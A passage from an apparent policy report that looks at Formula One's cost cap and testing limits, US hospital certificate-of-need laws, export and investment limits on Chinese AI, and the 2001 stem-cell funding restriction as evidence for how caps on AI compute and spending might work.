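Of the possible effects, slower development has the least evidence. On the day of the Bloomberg report, DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it claimed came close to the best models in coding and mathematics. The Next Web reports that DeepSeek trained a version of V4 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's claims about its own model deserve some suspicion, and Chinese AI might have been further ahead without the restrictions. But if the investment rule slowed the leading Chinese developers, the effect was too small to see from outside.

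Even a clear slowdown would be hard to attribute to the investment rule. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a developer that can't buy enough chips may have less use for extra money. Zhipu's Entity List designation came with export restrictions as well as the investment ban, so its later progress can't be used to measure the effect of either one alone. American investors also had nearly 17 months' warning between Biden's order and the start of the rule, so comparing 2024 with 2025 would miss any investment they had already abandoned. From April 2026, the Chinese instructions make it harder still to tell which government's limits kept an American investor away.

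A difference-in-differences study of the outbound rule could use Chinese biotechnology as the comparison group, because the rule has covered AI since January 2025 but would cover biotechnology only under the new proposal. The study could control for investors' general retreat from China, but not for the chip controls, which hurt AI companies far more than drug companies.

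## Formula One's cost cap and testing limits

Formula One teams, like frontier AI developers, compete to develop expensive technology, and they have accepted limits on both spending and research. Since 2021, a cost cap has limited what each team spends on its cars. Separate rules limit wind-tunnel time and the compute for airflow simulations. The cap changed at least some decisions at a rich team, but there is little evidence that it made the racing closer.

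### The voluntary agreement of 2009

The teams first tried to limit themselves. In March 2009 Max Mosley, president of the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs the sport, was planning a cap on budgets. The European Union had told the FIA to stay out of commercial matters, and according to Rencken, in *How Mosley's legacy is still ruling F1*, the plan was meant to get around that restriction. The teams opposed Mosley through their own body, the Formula One Teams' Association (FOTA), and instead signed a Resource Restriction Agreement that limited staff numbers, spending on outside suppliers and aerodynamic testing.

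By late 2011 the teams could not agree on how to continue. After talks at the Brazilian Grand Prix failed, Ferrari and Red Bull gave notice that they were leaving FOTA, according to Autosport's *Ferrari and Red Bull Racing withdraw from FOTA*. That left FOTA with nine of the 12 teams, RNZ reported. Christian Horner, Red Bull's team principal, had already asked what FOTA's purpose would be without a deal on resources, according to F1Technical's *Ferrari and Red Bull leave FOTA*.

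Ferrari and Red Bull both said they still wanted to control costs, and Ferrari promised to help make the agreement "more effective and efficient". RaceFans doubted this, because the two teams had just left FOTA, the body best placed to agree on further cuts. They may have objected only to the terms. But Red Bull were the world champions and both teams were among the richest, so they had the most to lose from a strict limit. FOTA also could not enforce one, because a team could resign and keep racing.

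### What the cap covers

The FIA first planned a cap of $175 million a year, partly modelled on football's rules against overspending, according to RaceFans' *Why F1 should pay heed to Manchester City's two-year ban* (2020). It lowered the figure during the pandemic. City AM's *The Formula 1 cost cap* (2021) puts the cap at $145 million for the first year and $135 million from 2023.

| Season | Cap before adjustments |
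|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 million |
| 2022 | $140 million |
| 2023 to 2025 | $135 million |
| 2026 | $215 million |

The FIA adjusts these amounts for inflation and the number of races. The 2026 figure covers a season of up to 24 race weekends and rises by $1.8 million for each extra one, according to the FIA's *Section D* (2026), the part of its rulebook on team finances.

The 2026 cap is 59% higher than the previous figure of $135 million, but this overstates how far the cap has loosened, because the $135 million leaves out several years of inflation adjustments. The news site NewsAuto also attributes the increase to costs that the cap used to exclude and to the new hybrid engines, not to extra money for development.

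The cap covers the cost of designing, building, testing and racing the cars. It excludes marketing, property, legal work, much of the travel to races, bonuses up to a limit, and the pay of drivers and the three other highest-paid staff. A rich team can therefore still outbid a poor one for a star driver or chief designer.

The FIA's *Section E* (2026) sets a separate spending cap for engine manufacturers. Formula One History's *F1 2026*, a page on a fan website, gives the cap as $190 million for 2026. A team that makes its own engines has to report separately under each cap.

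A dollar cap is harder on teams in high-wage countries, so the FIA lets them deduct part of their wage bill. If average wages in a team's country are 25% above the average for all the teams' countries, $50 million of pay counts as $40 million. A dollar cap on AI research would need a similar correction for developers that pay different prices for compute.

### Signs that the cap binds

The $145 million cap could bind only some teams. In 2019, Mercedes won the championship and spent about $484 million, while Williams came last and spent $141 million, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). Williams would have been under the cap even though these totals include costs that the cap excludes. Mercedes would have had to cut its spending unless about 70% of it was exempt.

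In 2021 Mercedes declined to help test the following season's wet tyres because it could not fit the trip under the cap, according to RaceFans' *Why the budget cap could be F1's next battleground* (2021). The team's head, Toto Wolff, said the deciding factor was the damage from a crash at Imola, which he put at about $1 million. Wolff had an interest in making the cap sound restrictive, but without a cap, a team that had recently spent $484 million in a year would hardly have skipped a test over $1 million.

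Ferrari did the tyre test instead. The test helped the tyre supplier prepare for every team, but the cap gave each team a reason to leave the work to another. The 2026 rules address this by letting teams subtract a fixed amount from the spending counted under the cap for each day of tyre testing. A cap on AI spending could discourage shared safety work in the same way if it made no such allowance.

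### Accounts, audits and penalties

Each team reports its spending for the calendar year by the following 31 March. It sends audited accounts, a calculation of the costs that count toward the cap, and an auditor's assessment of whether the figures are complete and accurate. Four team leaders, including the finance chief and technical director, sign declarations, as does whoever ultimately controls the team. A second report, due on 30 June, covers the first four months of the current year. Teams must keep five years of records, including employees' emails.

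The FIA's Cost Cap Administration checks the reports and can also investigate after a complaint from a rival team. Such complaints can be well informed, because engineers at one team can often estimate what another team's new parts cost.

There are three main kinds of breach:

- In a procedural breach, a team files late or inaccurate papers, or fails to cooperate.
- A minor overspend is less than 2% above the cap, or up to $4.3 million in 2026. It brings a fine and possibly a sporting penalty, such as less aerodynamic testing or a lower cap in later years.
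- A material overspend is 2% or more. It brings a fine and a loss of points in the team championship, and the team may also face suspension from races or exclusion from the championship.

In 2021, the threshold between a minor and a material overspend was 5% of the cost cap. At that threshold, a team could now exceed the cap by more than $10 million and the overspend would still count as minor.

The FIA can settle procedural breaches and minor overspends directly with a team, but it can't deduct points in a settlement. Other cases go to a panel of independent judges. At least three judges hear each case, including at least one proposed by five or more teams.

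A team can breach the cost cap rules without overspending. Aston Martin's 2021 costs were below the cap, but the FIA still found a procedural breach (FIA, *AMR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32*, 2022). Being strict about paperwork matters because the cap depends on the teams' own accounts.

### Red Bull's overspend in 2021

Red Bull's case began as a disagreement about what counted. The team reported costs of £114.293 million for 2021, comfortably below the cap of £118.036 million. The FIA found that it had wrongly left out £5.607 million, according to the settlement, the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022). The overspend follows from these figures:

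114.293 + 5.607 − 118.036 = £1.864 million, or 1.6% of the cap

The settlement lists 13 mistakes, involving items such as catering, bonuses, apprenticeship levies, travel and the use of parts from stock. One was a clerical error in costs that a sister company, Red Bull Powertrains, had charged to the team. The FIA found no evidence that Red Bull had acted dishonestly or hidden anything.

The FIA officially found that Red Bull had exceeded the cap by 1.6%, but accepted that the overspend would have been only £432,652, or 0.37%, if the team had correctly accounted for a £1.431 million tax credit.

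Even the smaller sum might have mattered on the track. Max Verstappen of Red Bull beat Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes to the 2021 drivers' title on the last lap of the last race. According to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with 7m fine and reduced aero testing*, Hamilton said that he could have been champion if Mercedes had been able to spend another £300,000 on its car. He had a stake in the matter, and nobody can say what £300,000 would have bought. The settlement does not show that Red Bull spent the extra money on speed, but a team that wrongly books catering as exempt can spend that much more on its car.

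Red Bull paid a fine of $7 million, about three times its overspend. Under the current rules, fines don't count towards the cap, so an owner with enough money can pay one without spending less on the car. The other penalty affected the car directly by cutting Red Bull's aerodynamic testing by a tenth for 12 months.

As champions, Red Bull would normally have had 70% of the standard testing allowance, and the penalty reduced this to 63%. Autosport explained that the teams in second and third place would get 75% and 80%. The penalty therefore meant the runner-up would have 19% more testing than Red Bull instead of 7% more.

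The penalty did no visible harm at first, since Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. Less testing may hurt a team only later, when it designs its next car. McLaren took the team championship from Red Bull in 2024, but too much else changed in those two years to attribute the loss to the penalty.

### Wind-tunnel time and simulation compute

The testing limits restrict how much research a team can do, regardless of what it spends. Teams develop a car's shape by blowing air over a scale model in a wind tunnel and by simulating the airflow on computers (computational fluid dynamics). The FIA's *Section F* (2026) divides the year into six periods of about two months and sets a testing allowance for each.

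A team's testing allowance depends on its position in the championship. The champions get 70% of the standard amount, and each place further down adds five percentage points, up to 115% for tenth place and below. New teams also get 115%. The FIA recalculates the shares halfway through the year from the current standings.

| Limit in each testing period | First place | Seventh place | Tenth place or new team |
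|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| New car shapes in simulations | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Simulation compute, in million units | 4.2 | 6 | 6.9 |

The weakest team gets 64% more testing than the strongest. The proposed caps on AI research compute have no such sliding scale. Adding one would hold back the leading company most, but it would also help other companies reach the frontier.

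The FIA meters simulation compute with a formula:

units = processor cores × running time in seconds × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 3,600

A simulation that uses 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for ten hours uses 1,000 × 36,000 × 3 ÷ 3,600 = 30,000 units. The champions could run 140 of these in a period, which is equivalent to running about 1,040 such cores continuously for eight weeks. This is a tiny fraction of the computing a frontier developer uses.

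Teams must declare the computers they use, down to the model of the processor and its location. The clock speed they report must be the highest the processor could reach during the run, which stops them from understating it. Until 2028, teams may run the simulations only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that AI developers use. The output of each run must include all the information needed to check the formula.

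The formula counts processor cycles, not useful work, so a fixed allowance lets teams do more as chips and software improve. The FIA therefore revises the limits periodically. It also requires any type of computer a team declares to be available to all the other teams, so that no team gains from a private design.

The separate limit on the number of car shapes makes the compute limit harder to exploit, because a team limited only on compute could try a huge number of shapes in crude simulations. Other rules are meant to stop teams from counting two shapes as one. For example, the left and right sides of a model must match, so that a team can't test a different design on each side. Wind-tunnel models must not change while the air is moving, and cameras record every run.

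The FIA counts any machine learning based on simulation results as part of a restricted simulation, but its compute limit applies only to the step that solves the airflow equations. On this wording, a team could apparently train a large model on its past simulations without using up its compute allowance, and the model could then help it choose which shapes are worth a full simulation. A cap on AI training runs has the same gap if it leaves out the computing used to prepare data.

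Teams have 14 days after each testing period to report what they used. They must also store the digital shape behind each simulation for two years, so the FIA can later count the different shapes. AI developers could keep similar records of their experiments, but an auditor would find it much harder to tell whether two training runs were the same experiment.

### Work outside the racing team

The obvious way for a racing team to get around a spending cap is to do the work in another part of the business. Ferrari makes road cars, and Red Bull, Mercedes and Aston Martin have sister companies that sell engineering outside the sport. Adrian Newey, for many years Red Bull's leading designer, worked on both its racing cars and the RB17, a track car for wealthy customers, and an idea from one could easily help the other.

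The public does not know how much racing work has moved this way, because the FIA keeps the teams' submissions confidential. The FIA appears to take the danger seriously, since its rules cover a team's parent companies, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and anyone with significant influence over it. The group's main companies must report together and account for at least 98% of what the group spends on the team's racing. The team must then add whatever its other affiliates spend.

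A sister company could do expensive work for a team and charge almost nothing, so the team must count the price it paid or the fair market value, whichever is higher, toward the cap. If a sister company designs a part worth $2 million and charges $500,000, the whole $2 million counts. The same applies if the team pays nothing, or if a supplier gives the team a discount for the sake of its business with the parent company.

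When an engineer divides their time, a team may exclude part of their pay only if the other work is on a short list, which includes making engines, supporting another team that buys its parts, and taking part in an FIA safety project. Road cars are not on the list, so the full pay of an engineer who spends half the year on a racing car and half on a road car seems to count toward the cap. This removes the temptation to exaggerate the time spent on road cars, but it overstates what the team spends on racing.

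Intellectual property can move between companies even more easily than people can. A design that a sister company hands over free of charge should count at fair value, but that value is hard to estimate, and a useful idea may leave no record. The FIA can also reopen old accounts. If a project no longer meets the conditions for being outside Formula One, the team must add back everything it excluded for that project in the previous two years. If it had excluded $3 million in each year, the extra $6 million would be 2.8% of the 2026 cap, enough to put a team that had spent up to the cap in material breach.

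From 2026 the cap includes the yearly depreciation of racing equipment, the part of its purchase price that a company charges to each year. A team could have written off a new machine in 2025 and then used it for years without any of its price counting toward the cap. The FIA therefore adds such write-offs back when the team uses the machine for work on its racing car.

The testing limits also cover work done by outsiders. If a university or a carmaker studies the airflow around a Formula One car for its own purposes and later gives a team the results, the work counts against that team's allowance. Test data must also stay with the team that produced it. Otherwise Red Bull, which owns two teams, could pool their allowances.

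An AI regulator would need rules like these for groups such as Google or SpaceX, but its task would be harder than the FIA's. A racing car's front wing has few other uses, while a technique for training a model to write better advertisements may also improve a frontier model.

### Whether the racing became closer

The FIA gave the cap three aims: a more balanced championship, fairness, and financially stable teams. *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, a student thesis from Copenhagen Business School, analysed all races from 1998 to 2023 and found no evidence that the cap had improved balance within races, within seasons or between seasons. One of its measures was the correlation between the order of the teams in different seasons, which is weaker when teams change places a lot.

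That doesn't show the cap failed. The data include only three seasons under the cap, and the sport introduced completely new car rules in the second. Red Bull was much better than its rivals at designing cars for those rules. A good early design can keep a team ahead for years, and a cap may even prolong the lead because rivals can no longer spend more to correct their mistakes.

The 2021 season took place after the cap began but before the new cars arrived. Drivers from seven of the ten teams finished in the top three at least once in the first 15 races, according to City AM. But one season is very little evidence, and the cars still depended heavily on earlier, uncapped spending. Rich teams also kept the buildings, tools and knowledge they had already paid for. The sliding scale for testing started in the same year, so even a clear improvement could not have been attributed to the cap alone.

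A researcher might try to separate these effects by comparing the teams that had to cut their budgets with those that didn't. The two groups contrast well, since the three richest teams together had spent about as much as the other seven. But championship points would be a misleading measure, because one team's loss is another's gain. If the cap moved 50 points from Mercedes to Williams, a difference-in-differences estimate would show an effect of 100 points. Gaps in lap time would be a better measure, though the new car rules would still bias the comparison if they favored either rich or poor teams.

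McLaren, which buys its engines from Mercedes, won the team championship in 2024 and 2025. Supporters of the cap can cite this as a sign that a team can now win without a large carmaker's backing, though good management could also explain the wins.

If a cap lowers a team's spending and its income stays the same, the team's profit rises by the amount saved. In 2019 Mercedes spent about $307 million more than it received in prize money, and Williams about $81 million more, so sponsors and owners had to cover the difference. Teams' finances have since improved, but the sport's audience and sponsorship also grew after 2021, and no study seems to have isolated the cap's effect.

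### What carries over to AI

Formula One had 11 teams in 2026, and about as many companies are at or near the AI frontier. With so few participants, a small regulator can get to know each one's accounts well, and rivals can watch each other closely.

The FIA can also exclude a team from the only championship that makes a Formula One car worth building. FOTA lacked that power, and few governments have an equivalent over AI developers. The United States could shut a developer out of its market, which would severely penalize an American company, but a company elsewhere could continue with other customers. A national cap would then resemble the 2009 agreement, under which a team that disliked the terms could leave and keep racing.

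Slow enforcement is another difficulty. The FIA settled with Red Bull in October 2022, more than ten months after the end of the season it concerned. An AI developer could train and release a new model in that time. A regulator would therefore need to see compute records during development, much as the FIA collects reports after each testing period.

The teams' commercial interests made their cap much easier to accept. Spectators care who wins, not whether the cars are half a second faster than last year, so if every team spends $100 million less, the show is as good as before and the owners are richer. AI customers, however, care how capable a model is in absolute terms, so developers that slowed down together would have a less valuable product to sell. They would also save money, which would appeal to a company burning as much cash as OpenAI, but their investors are paying for the chance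 of a far larger prize than a racing title.

The FIA also did not set out to slow technical progress. Teams could spend their money on whatever made the car fastest, and a team under a tight budget has a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. Formula One is therefore better evidence that an auditor can enforce a cap on technical rivals than that such a cap slows technical progress.

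## Reviews of hospital capital spending in the United States

In the 1960s, American states began to restrict what hospitals could build and buy. Under a certificate-of-need law, a hospital must get the state's approval before it adds beds or spends more than a set amount on buildings or equipment. The early laws seem to have slowed the growth in beds, but hospitals invested more in other things and their total investment hardly changed.

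### Why states introduced the reviews

When these laws began, insurers generally repaid hospitals for whatever a treatment cost. Insured patients had little reason to look for a cheaper hospital, so hospitals competed on facilities and used the latest equipment to attract doctors. *Health Planning* (Potetz, 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that inpatient costs rose by about 15% a year between 1970 and 1981 and names excess investment as a major cause.

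New York passed the first law requiring review of hospital investment in 1964. The National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974 made federal health funds conditional on states reviewing such investment, and by 1980 only Louisiana had no programme. The federal government never withheld the funds, as Hellinger (2009) notes. Congress repealed the requirement in 1986, and by 1990 eleven states had dropped their programmes. In January 2024, 35 states and the District of Columbia still had one, according to *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a research review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association.

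Under these laws, the state judges hospital projects one at a time and doesn't cap total investment. Under the 1974 Act, a local board of residents, insurers and health-care providers advised the state on whether the area needed each project. Potetz points out that local reviewers had little incentive to oppose projects, because people outside the area shared the cost. Refusals are still fairly rare. In seven states with recent data, regulators approved between 78% and 94% of applications, though the prospect of a review may have kept some hospitals from applying.

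### Fewer beds, more equipment

The best-known early test is *The impact of certificate of need controls on hospital investment* (Salkever and Bice, 1976). It used regression to estimate how investment varies with the presence of a law, allowing for other influences. Salkever and Bice's 1979 book on the same subject covers all states from 1968 to 1972, according to the *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies* by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes these laws.

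In the 1976 study, the laws slowed the growth in beds but increased investment in new services and equipment, and the total amount that hospitals invested did not fall. Suppose a state's hospitals would have invested $60 million in beds and $40 million in equipment. With such a law, they might invest $45 million in beds and $55 million in equipment. Bed investment would fall by a quarter but the total would still be $100 million, so the law would meet a goal of limiting beds but not one of limiting spending.

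Salkever and Bice suggest that regulators concentrated on beds, and that hospitals under pressure to expand put their money into equipment and services instead. Regulators also had less precise standards for judging whether an area needed a new machine.

The study has three weaknesses as evidence about these laws in general. It covers programmes that began before the federal Act, and its average across states could hide a few programmes that worked well. States that acted early may also have differed from the others in ways that affected investment.

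### How the money moves

A non-profit hospital with $10 million to invest might want to spend $6 million on a new wing and $4 million on equipment. If the state refuses the wing, the hospital still has the $6 million. It has no shareholders to pay, and although it could save the money or borrow less, its managers and doctors want it to grow. So it spends the money on the next project on its list that the state is likely to allow, perhaps a laboratory or a better operating theatre.

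A hospital can also change how it treats patients. A 1988 staff study for the Federal Trade Commission explains that a hospital might replace restricted equipment with more nursing and laboratory tests, which need no approval. This makes each treatment more expensive if the hospital would have chosen the cheapest combination without the law. Sloan and Steinwald found in 1980 that hospitals responded by spending more on labour, not on other capital.

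Hospitals can substitute in two ways when a review blocks a capital project. A hospital that can't build a new wing may spend the money on a laboratory instead, which leaves total spending unchanged but gives it fewer beds than it wanted. A hospital that can't buy equipment may use extra nursing to do part of the same job, in which case the law also fails to reduce much of the activity that the equipment was for.

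Research on medical scanners shows two more ways around the rules. Perry found in 2017 that hospitals relied on mobile scanners, which the rules didn't cover, and stopped using them once the state let hospitals buy their own. In 2015, Horwitz and Polsky compared counties on either side of state borders. Where only one side required approval for MRI scanners, the unregulated side had 6.4 more scanners per million people. Other differences in state policy could explain part of the gap, but it was larger where no major river separated the two sides, which suggests that patients were crossing the border for scans.

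### What happened when states lifted the laws

If the laws had been holding back a lot of investment, it should have surged when states lifted them. *Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations* (Conover and Sloan, 1998) found no such surge. Neither spending on hospitals and doctors nor the number of beds rose in states that lifted their laws relative to states that kept them.

They also estimated the effect of laws that had been in force for some years. In their model, spending closes only part of the gap to its long-run level each year, so a small yearly effect builds up:

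long-run effect = yearly effect ÷ share of the gap closed each year

For hospital and other acute care, the yearly effect was a 0.9% cut and the share was 18.5%, so the long-run cut was 0.9 ÷ 0.185 ≈ 4.9%. Bed supply fell by about 2% in the long run. But total health spending per person did not fall, apparently because spending outside hospitals rose. Costs per admission and per day in hospital also went up.

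Spending may not have surged after repeal because the laws had never restricted much, or because hospitals had already found other uses for the money. From 1983, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, also paid hospitals a flat amount per diagnosis, which gave them less reason to overinvest. Conover and Sloan still found no surge after adjusting for the possibility that states lifted the laws only where costs were already under control. Grabowski, Ohsfeldt and Morrisey (2003) similarly found that repeal brought no significant growth in nursing home spending by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Nursing homes had more and more empty beds at the time, so they had little reason to build.

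Section 1122 of the Social Security Act, a related federal programme, limited reimbursement instead of requiring approval for projects. States could advise the federal government not to reimburse a hospital for a project's interest and depreciation. Conover and Sloan estimated that this cut acute-care spending by about 10% in the long run, twice the effect of the certificate-of-need laws. However, they found no significant effect on hospital spending alone, even though the programme targeted hospitals. The Federal Trade Commission study found that Section 1122 lowered costs only at hospitals with many Medicare patients, and only in states that also had a certificate-of-need law. A limit on reimbursement may therefore work best on organisations that depend heavily on the funder imposing it.

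### Where the studies conflict

Most studies find that the laws reduce the number of beds, but estimates of the reduction vary. Conover and Sloan estimated 2%, Joskow about 6% in 1980, and Hellinger about 10% in 2009. Studies that follow states as they lift or relax their laws tend to find no increase in beds. The larger estimates may therefore partly reflect other differences between states.

Estimates differ on whether certificate of need laws raise or lower spending. *Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) lists one study in which the laws raised hospital spending by 20.6% and another in which they lowered spending by 1.8%. The 20.6% figure depends on a statistical correction that Courtemanche and Garuccio consider unconvincing. Bailey and Hamami (2023) found that health spending per person fell by 3% after four states repealed their laws. The Federal Trade Commission study,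 which covered 3,708 hospitals in 1983 and 1984, estimated that doubling every review threshold would cut hospital costs by 1.4%.

The evidence that the laws keep out new competitors is stronger. Stratmann and colleagues studied ambulatory surgery centres, which compete with hospitals for operations that don't need an overnight stay. Six states stopped requiring approval for these centres between 1991 and 2019, and the number of centres per person rose by more than 40% overall and more than 90% in rural areas. Conover and Sloan found no such effect in 1998, but the newer study covers a longer period and allows for effects that differ between states. So the laws probably bound newcomers, even if established hospitals found other ways to spend their money.

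### Splitting projects, building early and blocking rivals

A spending threshold gives hospitals a reason to split projects. In 1986, Tennessee reviewed capital projects above $1 million. A hospital planning a $1.8 million renovation could have avoided review by dividing it into two $900,000 stages, unless the state added them together. It is unclear how often hospitals did this. Conover and Sloan found that the level of the threshold rarely made a difference, which may be because splitting was easy or because the reviews had little effect anyway.

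Developers could similarly split a training run into stages that each fall below a compute limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly guards against this by setting a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models.

Hospitals also had a reason to invest before a law took effect, and Hellinger found in 1976 that they did, according to the Institute for Justice. This can make a law look more effective than it is. Suppose hospitals planned to invest $100 million in each of two years, but moved $20 million from the second year to the first to avoid review. Investment would fall from $120 million to $80 million, an apparent cut of a third, though the two-year total would be unchanged.

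Established hospitals can use the process against their rivals as well. In Connecticut, any three people can force a public hearing on an application by asking for one in writing. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that, among Kentucky applications that needed a full review from January 2019 to May 2023, the state refused 57% of those that someone opposed and 16% of the rest. Decisions took an average of 10.2 months with opposition and 5.4 months without. Opponents may have picked the weakest applications, so these gaps don't measure the effect of opposition itself. In West Virginia, the state refused only 4% of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17% because of opposition from competitors.

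The laws don't seem to have made established hospitals richer, perhaps because they also stop those hospitals from expanding. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that operating margins in 2024 averaged 5.1% in states with the laws and 5.9% in states without them. This is a simple comparison, and the two groups of states differ in many other ways. An AI regulator that approved data centres or training runs one by one would give leading developers, who already have more money and compute, a similar chance to oppose newcomers.

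### If compute is the restricted input

A limit on data centres or training runs would leave developers with money to spend on better algorithms, data and staff. How much research this would preserve depends on how well those inputs replace compute. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on research compute and $5 billion on other research inputs. A rule halves the compute, and the developer moves the freed $2.5 billion to the other inputs, so its total spending stays at $10 billion in every row of this table.

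| How well other inputs replace compute | Effect on research output |
|---|---|
| Perfectly, dollar for dollar | None |
| Partly (output follows the square root of compute × other inputs) | 13% lower |
| Not at all (every project needs both in equal amounts) | 50% lower |

In the middle row, output falls from √(5 × 5) = 5 to √(2.5 × 7.5) ≈ 4.33. The loss is larger if research relies more on compute. If compute starts at $8 billion of the $10 billion and has a weight of 0.8 in the formula, halving it lowers output by about 28%.

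Nobody knows which row is closest to frontier AI. Extra researchers without chips would soon run short of ways to test their ideas, which points towards the lower rows. But Chinese developers have built strong models despite American chip controls, which suggests that clever engineering can make up for some missing compute. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so if several developers tried to hire more at once, part of the money would go into higher salaries instead of more research.

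Hospitals are only a rough guide to AI development, because most of the studies measure spending and equipment, not how well one input substitutes for another. The studies do suggest that a regulator shouldn't judge a compute limit by the number of data centres it prevents. A local moratorium could also push data centres across the border, much as approval rules seem to have done with scanners.

A regulator might respond by restricting the other inputs too. Salkever and Bice warned against doing this for hospitals, because states would struggle to review large numbers of small investments. The problem would be worse in AI, where a regulator would have to review new hires, data purchases and thousands of small experiments.

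## The 2001 limit on US federal money for stem cell research

In August 2001, the US government restricted the use of federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells but did not restrict any other source of funding. American research in the field seems to have fallen behind for about three years and then mostly caught up. The recovery began before state governments had paid out any of the money meant to replace federal grants.

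### What the policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to treat diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Extracting the cells destroys an embryo a few days old, which many people consider wrong. The extracted cells can keep dividing, producing a supply called a line that laboratories can share.

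Since 1995, Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and Thomson had relied on money from the company Geron. In August 2000, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, offered to fund work on stem cell lines that others had created. It invited applications, but the new Bush administration froze them early in 2001.

President Bush announced his own policy on 9 August. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) explains that federal grants could pay for research only on stem cell lines that already existed, and not for creating new ones. The existing lines had to come from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, donated with consent and without payment. The policy did not restrict funding from companies, charities or state governments.

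NIH had never made a grant for human embryonic stem cell research before the policy, so the policy took away no existing grants. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), the main study of the policy's effects, puts federal spending on this research at about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. Federal funding therefore grew under the restriction, but researchers had expected to be freer in how they used it.

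### The missing lines

Bush said more than 60 lines existed. NIH eventually listed 78 as eligible, but researchers could get only 21, according to *Stem Cell Research* (Johnson and Williams, 2009). The NIH registry shows that all nine lines from one Californian company and all six from a Swedish institute failed to grow properly. Another 16 listed lines belonged to Göteborg University, which had none available.

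Agres reported in *Coming clean on stem cells* that an NIH official later admitted an early, 71-line version of the list was probably misleading, because only a fraction of the lines were ready to ship. Most of the older lines had also grown on mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them less useful for treating patients. In 2007, the director of NIH told a Senate committee that he couldn't see how research could keep its momentum with the lines available.

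The policy was stricter than Bush had announced, because it covered 21 lines instead of 60, or about a third as many. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it let developers use only approved techniques without checking how many of them worked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit developers to approved techniques for mid-sized training runs.

### Keeping the money apart

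A laboratory could work on both approved and unapproved lines if it kept federal money away from the unapproved ones. Furman and colleagues write that this required physically separate laboratories. But under the NIH guidance quoted in *How to Conduct Non-Federal Stem Cell Research* (Kenney, 2005), a scientist could even create new lines in an ordinary university laboratory if the university charged all the costs to other funders.

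Suppose a scientist spends 50% of their time on an NIH project, 30% on unapproved lines and 20% on teaching. The university may charge half of the scientist's salary to NIH, but it has to pay the 30% from another source. NIH could have argued that because it paid half the salary, it was supporting half of everything the scientist did. That would have prevented anyone with a federal grant from working on unapproved lines.

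On 29 March 2002, more than seven months after the policy began, NIH posted a clarification that bookkeeping was enough, according to Brickley's *US stem cell rules clarified*. Many laboratories still bought duplicate equipment. California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research* reports that they feared criminal or civil penalties, and that universities got nearly two thirds of their research budgets from the federal government.

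Kenney thought that a university that made an honest accounting error would probably have to do little more than refund the money, but that in an extreme case the government might suspend its federal research funding. He gave the example of a university with $35 million of federal research and $1 million of research on unapproved lines. Such a university would have good reason to be more careful than the rules required, or to avoid the unapproved work altogether.

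The extra work also discouraged individual scientists. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells turn into brain cells, said he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other things, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

### Measuring the American shortfall

Furman and colleagues started with 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited them. They classed each citing paper as American or foreign by its corresponding author's address, then compared the two groups. As a control, they used 51 core articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. This field also took off in the United States in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it, and researchers couldn't easily switch between the two fields.

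Suppose that before the policy, Americans wrote 100 citing papers for every 100 foreign ones in both fields, and that the American figure later fell to 45 for stem cells and 90 for RNA interference, the control field. American stem cell research would then be at 45 ÷ 90 = 50% of the level expected from the control field. The actual regression also adjusts for each article's age and popularity and for the calendar year.

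The study repeated the comparison with two other control groups: articles that appeared next to the stem cell articles in the same journals, and research on adult and animal stem cells. The table shows how far American research fell short relative to each.

| Period | RNA interference | Neighbouring articles | Other stem cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 37% | 28% (not significant) |
| 2002 to 2003 | 59% | 46% | 36% |
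| 2004 to 2007 | 29% | 23% | none |

All three comparisons show a large shortfall in 2002 and 2003 and a smaller one, or none, afterwards. Furman and colleagues distrust the last column because biologists could move from embryonic stem cells to other kinds, but such moves would have increased American research on other stem cells and made the shortfall look larger. The United States may have been unusually strong in RNA interference, which would make the first column too high, or the policy may have discouraged work on other stem cells too.

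The shortfall relative to RNA interference peaked at 60% in 2003 and fell to 21% by 2007, when it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The yearly shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to about 2.8 years of expected research, if the expected amount was the same each year. The proportion lost was probably smaller than this total implies, because the field was growing and the worst years came early.

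The estimate for 2001 is hard to attribute to the policy. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a decision in August could hardly have halved that year's output. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election also contributed, but the courts didn't settle that election until December 2000. American research was more than a third below the predicted level in 1999, although that estimate is marginally significant and the gap had mostly closed by 2000. Some of the measured shortfall may be noise.

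### A study that found no overall effect

By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the limit had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American researchers contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference.

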